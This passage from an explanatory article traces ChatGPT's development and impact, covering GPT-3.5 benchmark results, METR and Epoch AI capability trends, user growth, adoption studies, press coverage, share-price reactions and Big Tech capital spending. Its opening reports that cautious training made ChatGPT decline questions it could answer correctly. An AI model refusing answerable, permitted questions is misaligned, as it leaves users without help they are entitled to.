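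Some of ChatGPT's faults came from its training. It was often long-winded, which OpenAI attributed partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. Training the model to be more cautious also made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

### Small gains from fine-tuning

Ye and colleagues tested six models, from davinci to gpt-3.5-turbo, on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language task. They found text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo comparable on most of them. They concluded that RLHF made answers more like a person's but did little to improve performance. The table gives some of their results when the prompt included three worked examples. The two sentiment rows show the percentage of correct answers, and the other rows show F1, a score out of 100 for how well the model's answers overlap with the reference answers.

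| Task | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions about a laptop's features | 83 | 85 | 86 | 91 |
| Opinions about aspects of a restaurant | 89 | 92 | 93 | 95 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 1.1) | 85 | 83 | 90 | 81 |
| Finding names in news text (CoNLL 2003) | 36 | 62 | 58 | 58 |
| Finding people, places and similar items (ACE 2005) | 27 | 36 | 54 | 48 |

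The text-davinci-003 model, which introduced RLHF, scored almost the same as text-davinci-002 on the two sentiment tasks and slightly lower on CoNLL 2003. It scored 18 points higher on ACE 2005, but two points lower when the prompt included one worked example. From text-davinci-003 to gpt-3.5-turbo, scores rose on some tasks and fell on others.

The base model, code-davinci-002, often scored higher than the models fine-tuned from it. With three examples, it got 97% on the laptop reviews and 98% on the restaurant reviews. Ye and colleagues tested it on only 100 items per dataset, compared with up to 1,000 for text-davinci-002 and the full datasets for the two newest models, so small differences mean little. Still, a skilled user could already get very good results from code-davinci-002 in March 2022.

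gpt-3.5-turbo's reading-comprehension results were partly an artifact of the scoring. Suppose the reference answer is "1506" and a model writes "It happened in 1506". An exact-match test gives it nothing. Its F1 is 40, because it contains the whole reference answer but only one of its four words is in that answer. Without worked examples, gpt-3.5-turbo tended to write full sentences like this and had an F1 of 55 on SQuAD 1.1. With three examples it gave shorter answers, and its F1 rose to 81. It still trailed text-davinci-003, possibly because it was a smaller model, though Ye and colleagues could only guess at its size.

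A more serious limitation is that gpt-3.5-turbo came out three months after ChatGPT, and OpenAI had updated the chatbot in between. If the updates helped, the November version was weaker than gpt-3.5-turbo. If OpenAI had also moved to a smaller, cheaper model, the November version could have been stronger on some tasks. The Fudan results are therefore good evidence about the GPT-3.5 family but only indirect evidence about ChatGPT at launch.

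A test on programming questions separates the effect of the new base model from that of RLHF more clearly. Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code*, gave three models 530 questions from Python courses. text-davinci-001 answered 37.5% correctly, text-davinci-002 64.5% and text-davinci-003 65.5%. The new base model came with 143 more correct answers, and RLHF with five more. Much of the first gain came from questions that contained code, where accuracy rose from 30% to 59%, but accuracy also rose from 53% to 76% on questions without code.

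### GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 side by side

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, on which guessing would score 25%. HumanEval asks a model to write short Python functions, which a computer then checks. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Savelka and colleagues cite the earlier results.

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
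|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Under 30% to over 50%, depending on the subject | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | 28.8% (Codex, GPT-3's 2021 descendant for code) | 48.1% | 67.0% |

GPT-3.5 was far better than GPT-3 at both. That improvement took 21 months, from GPT-3's release in June 2020 to the new base model's release in March 2022. GPT-4 followed a year later and was again much better. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 around the top 10%.

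GPT-3.5 was also not far ahead of other developers' models. On MMLU, the best language model from outside OpenAI was U-PaLM, a version of Google's PaLM. It scored 70.7%, slightly higher than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had a clear lead in programming, where PaLM solved 26.2% of the HumanEval problems. Google had described PaLM in April 2022 but had not released it, so the public could not compare the two.

OpenAI also tested how much RLHF adds to GPT-4 by giving the multiple-choice exam questions to both the base model and the version fine-tuned with RLHF. On average, they did equally well. The company concluded that the model's exam abilities came mainly from its original training. This fits the pattern among the GPT-3.5 models, where a new base model brought the large gain and later fine-tuning made little difference.

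OpenAI even predicted part of GPT-4's improvement. Shortly after training began, it estimated the model's final loss with the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the computing power used for training and a, b and c are constants fitted to smaller models. The estimate was accurate, even though none of those models had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI also made good predictions of how often GPT-4 would solve most groups of HumanEval problems, though it was too optimistic about the easiest group. It could not predict that GPT-4 would reverse the trend on Hindsight Neglect, a task on which larger models had tended to do worse.

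### ChatGPT's date on the long-run trends

Individual tests are poor guides to progress over many years, because the weakest models fail nearly every question and the strongest ones answer nearly all of them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a scale based on how long tasks take people. They work at METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. They timed skilled professionals on software tasks lasting from a second to many hours, and then fitted this curve to each model's results:

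```
P(success) = σ( β · (log h − log t) )
```

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. As in the reward model's formula, σ turns a number into a probability. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. A model with a horizon of four minutes and a β of 1 would have an 80% chance of success on a one-minute task and a 20% chance on a 16-minute task.

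GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. In January, METR (2026) revised its estimate of GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. The increase from two seconds to 3.5 minutes is nearly seven doublings in 49 months, or about one every seven months. METR estimates the same rate for the whole period from 2019 to 2025, so GPT-4 was about as capable as the long-run trend would suggest.

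GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 lie between these two on METR's chart, but their positions are less reliable. The original models were no longer available, so Kwa and colleagues tested substitutes that OpenAI described as equivalent and plotted them at the originals' release dates. The substitute for GPT-3.5 was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI trained in a similar way to text-davinci-003. METR's point for March 2022 may therefore include improvements OpenAI made later that year, and the chart has no point for ChatGPT itself.

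The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The scores below come from an earlier edition of the index, in which InstructGPT can stand in for GPT-3.

| Model | Date | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | January 2022 | 104.6 | 80.0 to 111.7 |
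| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2023 | 117.2 | 100.6 to 121.9 |

Any jump in 2022 came in March. The best earlier model in the index, Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, had scored 110.0 that January. Epoch AI estimates that models without special training in step-by-step reasoning improved by about six points a year. At that rate, GPT-3.5 was roughly 1.3 years ahead of the trend, though the confidence intervals are wide enough that it may not have been ahead at all. Even a 1.3-year lead would be far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

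There was no such jump in scores when ChatGPT was released. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that came out nearly a year after ChatGPT scored about the same as GPT-3.5 had in March 2022. GPT-4, released a year after GPT-3.5, scored about seven points higher, which was close to the usual pace of improvement.

Progress did speed up later. Epoch AI's April 2026 study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, found a faster pace on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a similar one in METR's time horizons to October 2024. The study's index data start with GPT-3.5 in March 2022, so they cover ChatGPT's release.

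These measures work less well for newer models. MMLU soon stopped distinguishing the best models. *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on a Chinese family of models, gives 86.4% for the original GPT-4 and 86.7% for a version released 13 months later. Over the same period, OpenAI's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 52.9% to 73.4%. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because METR had too few tasks that long. METR (2026) also lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20% after correcting a modeling mistake.

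These problems mostly affect the newest systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a critical reanalysis of METR's data from October, still gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four minutes. The main difficulty with the 2022 models is that nobody can run new tests on the originals through OpenAI's API. OpenAI told developers to stop using the text-davinci models by 4 January 2024.

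### What the test scores miss

Most of these tests check whether a model can answer one question correctly. People who used ChatGPT also cared whether it understood a follow-up question, stayed on the subject and admitted a mistake. None of the nine kinds of task in the Fudan comparison measures these abilities, so a model could improve greatly at all three without scoring higher.

OpenAI had people compare GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's answers to 5,214 prompts submitted to ChatGPT and the API, and they preferred GPT-4's 70% of the time. That corresponds to a lead of about 150 Elo points, compared with about 300 for InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and judges. But it suggests that teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions pleased users at least as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did, even though that step raised bar exam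 scores from near the bottom of test takers to near the top.

RLHF may also have reduced the number of false statements. In its launch post, OpenAI credited the method with substantial reductions in untruthful output, but gave no figures. GPT-4 provides better evidence. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF then improved it greatly. But the same training weakened the match between the model's confidence in its answers and how often it was right, which had been close in the base model.

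The evidence for greater reliability is weaker. To test how easily the models went wrong, Ye and colleagues added a distracting sentence to the SQuAD 1.1 passages. The F1 score fell by about 20 points for text-davinci-001 and about 23 for gpt-3.5-turbo. Savelka and colleagues showed ChatGPT a short program that divides a number by the count of characters typed. ChatGPT explained every line correctly and wrote a working version of its own. But when asked what the program would print if someone typed 0, it chose the error message instead of the correct answer, 0.0.

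ChatGPT was better at conversation than earlier models, but its release didn't mark a sudden rise in what the best models could do. Developers who had followed every release since 2020 saw the new base model in March 2022 and text-davinci-003 two days before ChatGPT. Someone who had last tried GPT-3 in 2020 saw two and a half years of improvements at once when they tried ChatGPT.

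## ChatGPT's launch and the growth in its use

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, an OpenAI project from December 2021 that searched the internet and wrote answers to questions. The team modeled a conversational interface for GPT-3.5 on WebGPT's, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*, which draws on interviews with four people who worked on the product. They called it "Chat with GPT-3.5" before shortening the name, a change that Nick Turley, the head of product, remembers as a split-second decision.

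The chat format also had a technical purpose. In *The inside story of ChatGPT*, Kahn (2023) writes that OpenAI wanted to use reinforcement learning to make its language models easier to direct. A chatbot suited this method because people's replies would keep showing whether the last answer had helped.

### A release that OpenAI nearly abandoned

Early reactions were lukewarm. When OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, in 2022, hardly anyone noticed. The ChatGPT team also gave a prototype to about 50 friends and family members, and Turley emailed each of them every day. Liam Fedus, one of the researchers, recalls that about 10% used it daily. Two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. But Schulman, who remembers only 30 or 40 testers, told Manke that nobody raved about it. Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, told Kahn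 that people weren't sure what to talk to it about.

OpenAI put the chatbot aside for a while and tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions. It lacked the right training data, and the expert bots were not popular with its own staff. In November, while image generators such as Stable Diffusion were attracting great interest, the company returned to the general chatbot. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman later told Forbes (quoted in Willison, 2025).

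The team still disagreed about what to release and when. Some wanted a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, while Schulman argued for keeping it general. Some wanted to wait for a more polished product, or for GPT-4. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a chatbot that generated false research. Others worried that a competitor would launch first. Schulman and Altman pushed for an early release, and Schulman chose November 30, which was two weeks away. The team canceled its Thanksgiving plans. Most of the system already existed, so they spent much of the two weeks looking for safety problems.

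In a poll on OpenAI's internal Slack, most employees predicted that ChatGPT would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users. When somebody suggested a million, others called it wildly optimistic, according to The Verge. Another press account put the highest bet at 100,000, though it may describe a different poll. Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth of the response ChatGPT received.

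Altman announced the chatbot on Twitter as "an early demo of what's possible". A few hours later, while the researchers slept, users in Japan overloaded the servers and the site crashed. Fedus says the team realized only the next day that the launch was a big event. Christina Kim, another researcher, remembers the monitoring dashboards as "always red". NeurIPS, a major AI conference, took place the same week, and ChatGPT soon dominated conversation there.

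### How many people used it in the first months

Facebook took ten months to reach the million users that ChatGPT had within five days, according to Kahn.

The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, based on data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb, Taipei Times reported. UBS also estimated that it had about 13 million unique visitors a day that month, more than double December's number. Instagram had taken two and a half years to reach 100 million users, and TikTok about nine months from its worldwide release. The bank's analysts said they could not recall a faster rise in 20 years of following the internet.

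The New York Times published a much lower number. Two people with knowledge of the figures told the newspaper that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day after two months. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considers this number much more reliable because Similarweb estimates traffic from information supplied by some browser extensions.

*ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) cites a Pew Research Center poll which found that 14% of American adults had tried ChatGPT by March 2023. That is about 36 million people, so if the poll was accurate, the worldwide total was well above 30 million by then. The insiders could still have been right about January, since many people may have joined in the following weeks. The poll also counted anyone who had ever tried ChatGPT, so it cannot confirm the figure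 of 100 million monthly users. The safest conclusion is that ChatGPT had tens of millions of users after two months.

Even the lower figure represents very fast growth. A service that gains 15 million users a month reaches 100 million in less than seven months, faster than TikTok did. But fast growth does not require new technology. Meta's social network Threads, launched in July 2023 for people who already had Instagram accounts, passed 100 million users in less than a week.

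AI Impacts' method gives a very rough estimate of the discontinuity in adoption. GPT-3 took two years to reach a million sign-ups, or half a million a year. At that rate, growing from one million in June 2022 to 30 million would have taken 58 years. ChatGPT brought the total to 30 million by January 2023, so the discontinuity is about 57 years. This assumes linear growth. If sign-ups had been doubling every six months, the same increase would represent about two and a half years of growth, and ChatGPT would have been less than two years ahead of the trend. There are too few earlier counts to tell which assumption is better, so by AI Impacts' standards the jump may have been substantial but was not robust.

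### Weekly users since 2023

OpenAI has mostly announced weekly users since late 2023. These numbers are lower than monthly ones would be, because someone who opens ChatGPT once in March counts as a user for that month but for only one of its weeks. Writers often confuse the two. Willison, for example, gives 800 million monthly users for November 2025, but Altman had announced that number as weekly users a month earlier (Tech.eu, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*, 2025).

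极客公园 collected many of OpenAI's announcements. The March and August 2025 figures are from Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*, and the February 2026 figure is from BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Rocha (2026) reports in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* that Altman announced the latest increase at OpenAI's developer conference in September.

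| Date | Weekly users (millions) |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 |
| August 2024 | 200 |
| End of 2024 | 300 |
| February 2025 | 400 |
| End of March 2025 | 500 |
| August 2025 | 700 |
| October 2025 | 800 |
| February 2026 | 900 |
| September 2026 | 1,200 |

The number of weekly users doubled three times in the 23 months to October 2025, or about once every eight months, then took almost a year to grow by another half. A year after ChatGPT's launch, its weekly audience was about a twelfth of its 2026 size. The launch was a sudden jump compared with what came before, but most users arrived later, during several years of fast growth.

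OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It was still just short of that in the middle of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). On 31 July, OpenAI announced more than a billion active users, but this total covered all its products and the company did not say over what period it had counted them, so the total is not comparable with the weekly figures for ChatGPT.

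The most recent figure, from early December 2026, is still more than 1.2 billion weekly users. More than 100 million of them pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

These totals count some people more than once. OpenAI has counted logged-in users by account and other visitors by cookie, a small file that a website stores in a browser. Someone with two accounts, or someone who visits from a phone and a laptop without logging in, may count as two users. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* adds that it is unclear when OpenAI began including visitors without accounts in its public figures. Some of the growth between two announcements could therefore come from a change in counting. Nobody outside the company has a reliable estimate of how many separate people use ChatGPT.

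Comparisons with Facebook have similar problems. BNN Bloomberg reports that Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, but The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives eight and a half. The longer figure fits a count from Facebook's launch at Harvard in 2004, and the shorter one fits a count from its opening to the public in 2006. ChatGPT reached a billion faster and by a stricter measure, since its users were counted weekly and Facebook's monthly.

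### Changes in what people did

ChatGPT reached a different audience from the developers who had used GPT-3. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to sort a sample of conversations by topic without people reading them. OpenAI's own economists took part in the study. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing, while programming made up a small share. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of all messages. By July 2025, about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT.

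User counts can't show whether people changed their existing habits or just used ChatGPT as well. Records of what people did before and after the launch are better evidence. One source is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared its activity with that of similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with that of mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was worse at mathematics than at programming.

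The comparison matters because Stack Overflow might have been shrinking anyway. Suppose weekly posts fell from 100 to 60 on Stack Overflow and from 100 to 80 on the other sites. Without ChatGPT, Stack Overflow would presumably have fallen to 80 as well, so the effect is 20 posts out of 80, or 25%. These post counts are invented, but the researchers did find a 25% relative decline within six months of the launch. The decline was larger for the most popular programming languages. The estimate may be too low, because some people in Russia and China found ways to use ChatGPT and some mathematicians used it too.

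Scientific writing also changed. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. It predicted each word's 2024 frequency from its frequency in 2021 and 2022, then looked for words that far exceeded the prediction. "Delves" was more than 25 times as common as expected. The words that surged in 2024 were mostly matters of style, whereas those that surged during the Covid pandemic were mostly about the subject of the research.

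The researchers used this excess to estimate how many abstracts had been written or edited with a language model. If 10% of abstracts would normally contain at least one word from a certain list and 23.5% do, then something new has affected at least 13.5% of abstracts. The 10% and 23.5% are invented for illustration, but 13.5% is the study's minimum estimate for 2024. The true share is probably higher, since a model can edit an abstract without adding any of the listed words. The estimate covers all language models, not just ChatGPT. Because the figures are yearly and papers take months to publish, they also cannot show that the change began in November 2022. The Stack Overflow study is better evidence about the launch itself.

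For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64. Nearly 40% were using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) less than two years after ChatGPT's launch. By comparison, about 20% of Americans used the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995, and the same share used a personal computer three years after the IBM PC came out in 1981. At work, however, generative AI spread about as fast as the PC had.

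According to 极客公园, Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* found that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the PC or the internet. That figure can hardly be for the whole world, since only a tenth of the world's adults used ChatGPT in mid-2025, and its competitors would have needed more than two billion users of their own to make up the difference.

The choice of starting dates favors generative AI in these comparisons. If adoption is measured from the release of GPT-3's API in June 2020, it took four years to reach 40%. The comparison also ignores the PC's head start, since companies were selling PCs to households in the late 1970s. In addition, a household had to buy an expensive machine to start using a PC in 1981, while most people who tried ChatGPT already owned a phone or computer that could run it.

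### The makers' explanations

Schulman gave Manke several reasons for the chatbot's popularity. It was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality. It also made things up slightly less, which may have made it just reliable enough for people to accept. And people learned to use it by seeing what others did with it. Kahn also stresses that anyone could sign up for free, which The Verge reports shocked some Reddit users.

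Better answers alone cannot explain ChatGPT's sudden popularity. Two days before its launch, OpenAI had released a closely related model, text-davinci-003, on its API, and it attracted developers but no mass audience. That model probably shared much of the improvement in reliability, so fewer invented facts could have been necessary for ChatGPT's success without being what triggered it. Users evidently tolerated many errors, as the launch version "couldn't even do arithmetic," according to Fedus.

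ChatGPT differed from text-davinci-003 in its price, simple web page and training on conversations. All three changed on the same day, so comparing the two suggests that the changes together increased use, but can't show how much each contributed.

Before ChatGPT, the API's free credit already let people try the largest model at length for nothing, but few did. Free access probably did more to keep ChatGPT's large audience than to attract it, though earlier products offer only limited evidence of this. More than nine in ten weekly users still paid nothing in December 2026. Altman said that each exchange cost OpenAI a few cents in computing in the early months, and the total probably came to millions of dollars a month.

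Ease of use only partly explains ChatGPT's growth, because people had been able to type plain instructions on OpenAI's Playground page since January 2022. ChatGPT was still easier to use because users could ask follow-up questions and correct misunderstandings. Its page also looked like a messaging app instead of a tool for programmers. No experiment has tested how much each of these differences contributed to its growth.

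The best evidence that people needed one another's examples comes from the friends and family who tested the prototype. The chatbot was free and easy to use, but they had few other users to copy, and according to Brockman they did not know what to do with it. After the launch, Schulman saw his Twitter feed fill with screenshots of conversations. In the first 24 hours, people had ChatGPT fix computer code, invent a cookie recipe and write a scene for the television comedy Seinfeld. People who saw a screenshot got an idea for using the chatbot and could try it within minutes.

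The testers may have been almost as keen as the public, though. About 10% of them used ChatGPT every day. By UBS's estimates, about 13% of January 2023's users visited on an average day. Based on The New York Times' figures, the share was at most 17%, and lower if some people visited more than once a day. The comparison is uncertain, because 10% of 50 testers is only five people and the number comes from Fedus's memory. If it is roughly right, seeing other people's conversations did more to bring in new users than to make each of them use ChatGPT more often. OpenAI's employees could then have been right about how much a typical person would use the chatbot but badly underestimated how many people would try it.

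People find more uses for ChatGPT over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. They may have discovered new uses through other people, their own experiments or new features, but the data don't show which.

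## Attention, investment and policy after the launch

Press coverage of AI rose about sixfold in the six months after ChatGPT's launch, but most spending and lawmaking followed more slowly. The largest technology companies spent slightly less on buildings and equipment in 2023 than in 2022, and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, so later coverage, investment and policy may have been a response to the stronger model.

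### Searches, news and opinion

For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund collected articles about AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. The monthly average rose from 132 articles in the six months before the launch to 842 in the six months after. In the abstract, they describe this as a tenfold rise, but these counts give a 6.4-fold rise.

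The size of the increase is uncertain because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favor recent pages. It also varied by site, with coverage roughly tripling at BuzzFeed and growing about tenfold, from a very low level, at the five Indian sites.

Much of the new AI coverage did not mention ChatGPT. On most of the sites, 50% to 75% of the later articles mentioned it. If that range holds for the whole sample, 210 to 420 articles a month discussed AI without mentioning ChatGPT, well above the earlier total of 132.

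News coverage of AI had been growing since about 2015. An older study that Ryazanov and colleagues cite found that about 40% of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came from the final year, which implies growth of about 67% a year if the growth was exponential. At that rate, coverage would have taken 3.6 years to rise 6.4-fold. It took about half a year, which put coverage roughly three years ahead of the trend. Another study found that coverage fell after 2018, which would make the jump larger. Image generators were already attracting more coverage in the summer of 2022, but their share of the discussion shrank after ChatGPT came out.

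The response was fastest on social media. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) reports that daily mentions of ChatGPT or GPT on Twitter passed 100,000 within a few days of the launch and were still at 50,000 two weeks after it. News coverage built up over several months. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) found a sixfold rise in headlines from December to March and linked it partly to two later products, Microsoft's new Bing search engine and GPT-4.

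Google searches about AI also surged immediately after the launch. Ryazanov and colleagues describe interest in AI as "several orders of magnitude" higher than in the preceding year. An increase that large is hard to establish from Google Trends, which reports searches on a scale from 0 to 100.

The share of articles containing language about danger also rose, from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the number of such articles grew from about 50 a month to about 380. Two annotators read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were similar.

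Public opinion took longer to change. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, about two weeks after the launch. By August 2023 the figure was 52%. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the public warnings that followed GPT-4 may all have contributed to the increase. Most Americans had heard of ChatGPT by the spring of 2023, according to a Pew survey that VentureBeat (2023) cites.

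### How share prices responded

Eisfeldt and colleagues used share prices to measure how investors reacted to the launch. They started with 19,265 tasks that make up 923 occupations and had a language model judge which a tool like ChatGPT could help people do much faster. They then used millions of public employee profiles to estimate how much of each American company's work was exposed to the technology. Legal, financial and administrative work scored high, and manual work scored low.

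The researchers sorted companies into five groups by exposure and compared the top and bottom groups from 30 November to 14 December 2022. To remove the effect of general market movements, they calculated each group's abnormal return:

```
abnormal return = group's return − β × market's return
```

Here β measures how strongly the group's shares usually move with the market. If a group with a β of 1.2 gains 2% on a day when the market gains 1%, its abnormal return is 0.8%.

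Shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 0.44% a day, or almost 5% over the 11 trading days. The gap was similar when the researchers left out technology companies or compared companies within the same industry. They found no clear trend in the three months before the launch and no reversal in the three months after it.

The study covers a single event, so other news in those two weeks that favored companies with many office workers could have contributed. It also compares companies with one another, so it cannot show whether the launch raised the market as a whole. Still, the timing and the checks make ChatGPT the most likely explanation.

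Investors could have learned much of this earlier, because GPT-3.5 models had been on OpenAI's API since March 2022. The prices moved when the public saw what the technology could do.

The gap widened again in early March 2023, shortly before GPT-4. An earlier version of the study (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) puts the total gain by the end of March at more than 9%. GPT-4's effect is harder to isolate because investors already knew it was coming.

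### Google's "code red" and the rival chatbots

On 22 December 2022, SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* relayed a New York Times report that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai moved teams to work on AI products. Pichai later said he had not used the phrase himself, but he did not deny the alarm, according to Fortune (2023).

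Google had already built a conversational model called Meena in 2020, but executives refused to put it into the company's voice assistant because they thought it fell short of Google's safety and fairness standards, according to *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War*. In February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on Meena's successor, LaMDA. Google's market value fell by about $100 billion after Bard made a mistake in a demonstration. The company gave a limited group of the public access to Bard on 21 March.

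Other companies also released chatbots quickly. Microsoft introduced one in Bing in February, and Anthropic and the Chinese search company Baidu released theirs in March. New models usually take many months to develop, so most of these releases must have relied on work that began before ChatGPT. The companies had simply become more willing to release their chatbots. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, called the competition "a race to the bottom". Three years later, Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had declared a "code red" at OpenAI as Google's Gemini gained ground.

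### Money for start-ups and chips

On 23 January 2023, less than eight weeks after the launch, Microsoft (2023) announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" in OpenAI without disclosing the amount. Bloomberg reported a figure of $10 billion from an unnamed source, according to GeekWire. That would be ten times Microsoft's first investment, in 2019.

Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI in 2021, and The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022 that the two companies were in advanced talks about more funding. The negotiations therefore began before ChatGPT's launch, though the launch may have affected the size or terms of the deal.

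Start-ups were already raising large sums before the launch. In October 2022, the image-generation company Stability AI raised $101 million and the AI writing company Jasper raised $125 million. In 2023, investors put nearly $22 billion into generative AI start-ups in more than 400 deals, according to CB Insights figures cited in *Competition in the Age of Generative AI* (Song, 2024). Inflection AI alone raised $1.3 billion that June, nearly six times the combined total for Stability AI and Jasper.

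Song gives no comparable total for 2022, so these figures cannot show how sharply funding rose. A few very large deals dominate the 2023 total. If it includes Microsoft's reported $10 billion, that deal alone accounts for almost half.

Demand for chips changed more clearly. Nvidia designs most of the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. On 24 May 2023, it forecast sales of about $11 billion for the next quarter, up from $7.2 billion in the quarter just ended. Analysts had expected little growth. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled over the year, according to Epoch AI. The forecast came 25 weeks after the release of ChatGPT and ten weeks after that of GPT-4, so both could have contributed.

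### Capital spending rose later

Capital spending is money spent on long-lasting assets such as data centers and computers. The table's totals for the largest data-center operators come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The 2026 figure is the combined forecast of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

| Year | Capital spending ($ billions) | Change from previous year |
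|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | |
| 2021 | 131 | +35% |
| 2022 | 159 | +21% |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 720–740 | +73% to +78% |

Vanguard does not name the companies it counts, but its 2025 total matches the figure for the same four companies in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*.

Combined capital spending by Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon's cloud division fell in 2023, the first full year after the launch. Microsoft, already OpenAI's partner, increased its spending by 45%, but Meta and Amazon's cloud division cut theirs. Google's building program did not speed up noticeably until more than a year after its "code red". Nvidia's sales still soared because companies shifted money towards AI chips and because Nvidia also had other customers.

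Capital spending grew by about 28% a year between 2020 and 2022. At that rate it would have reached $204 billion in 2023, $261 billion in 2024 and $334 billion in 2025. Actual spending was below this trend in 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 it reached roughly the level the trend projected for 2026. The forecast for 2026 is close to the trend's level for 2028. The comparison is rough, because two years of growth make a poor baseline and Amazon's figures include its warehouses. Even so, the figures show growth speeding up over time, with no jump at the launch.

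Epoch AI found a similar pattern after adding Oracle to the group. The five companies' capital spending grew by 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI starts this trend just after GPT-4's release, but the date alone cannot show whether GPT-4, ChatGPT or competition between the companies caused the growth. Company accounts also do not separate AI spending from other capital spending.

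Spending has continued to rise. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is more than they spent in all of 2023. Their combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, was $62 billion over the latest 12 months, down 70% from a year earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in one day after reporting its results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply.

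### Warnings, hearings and laws

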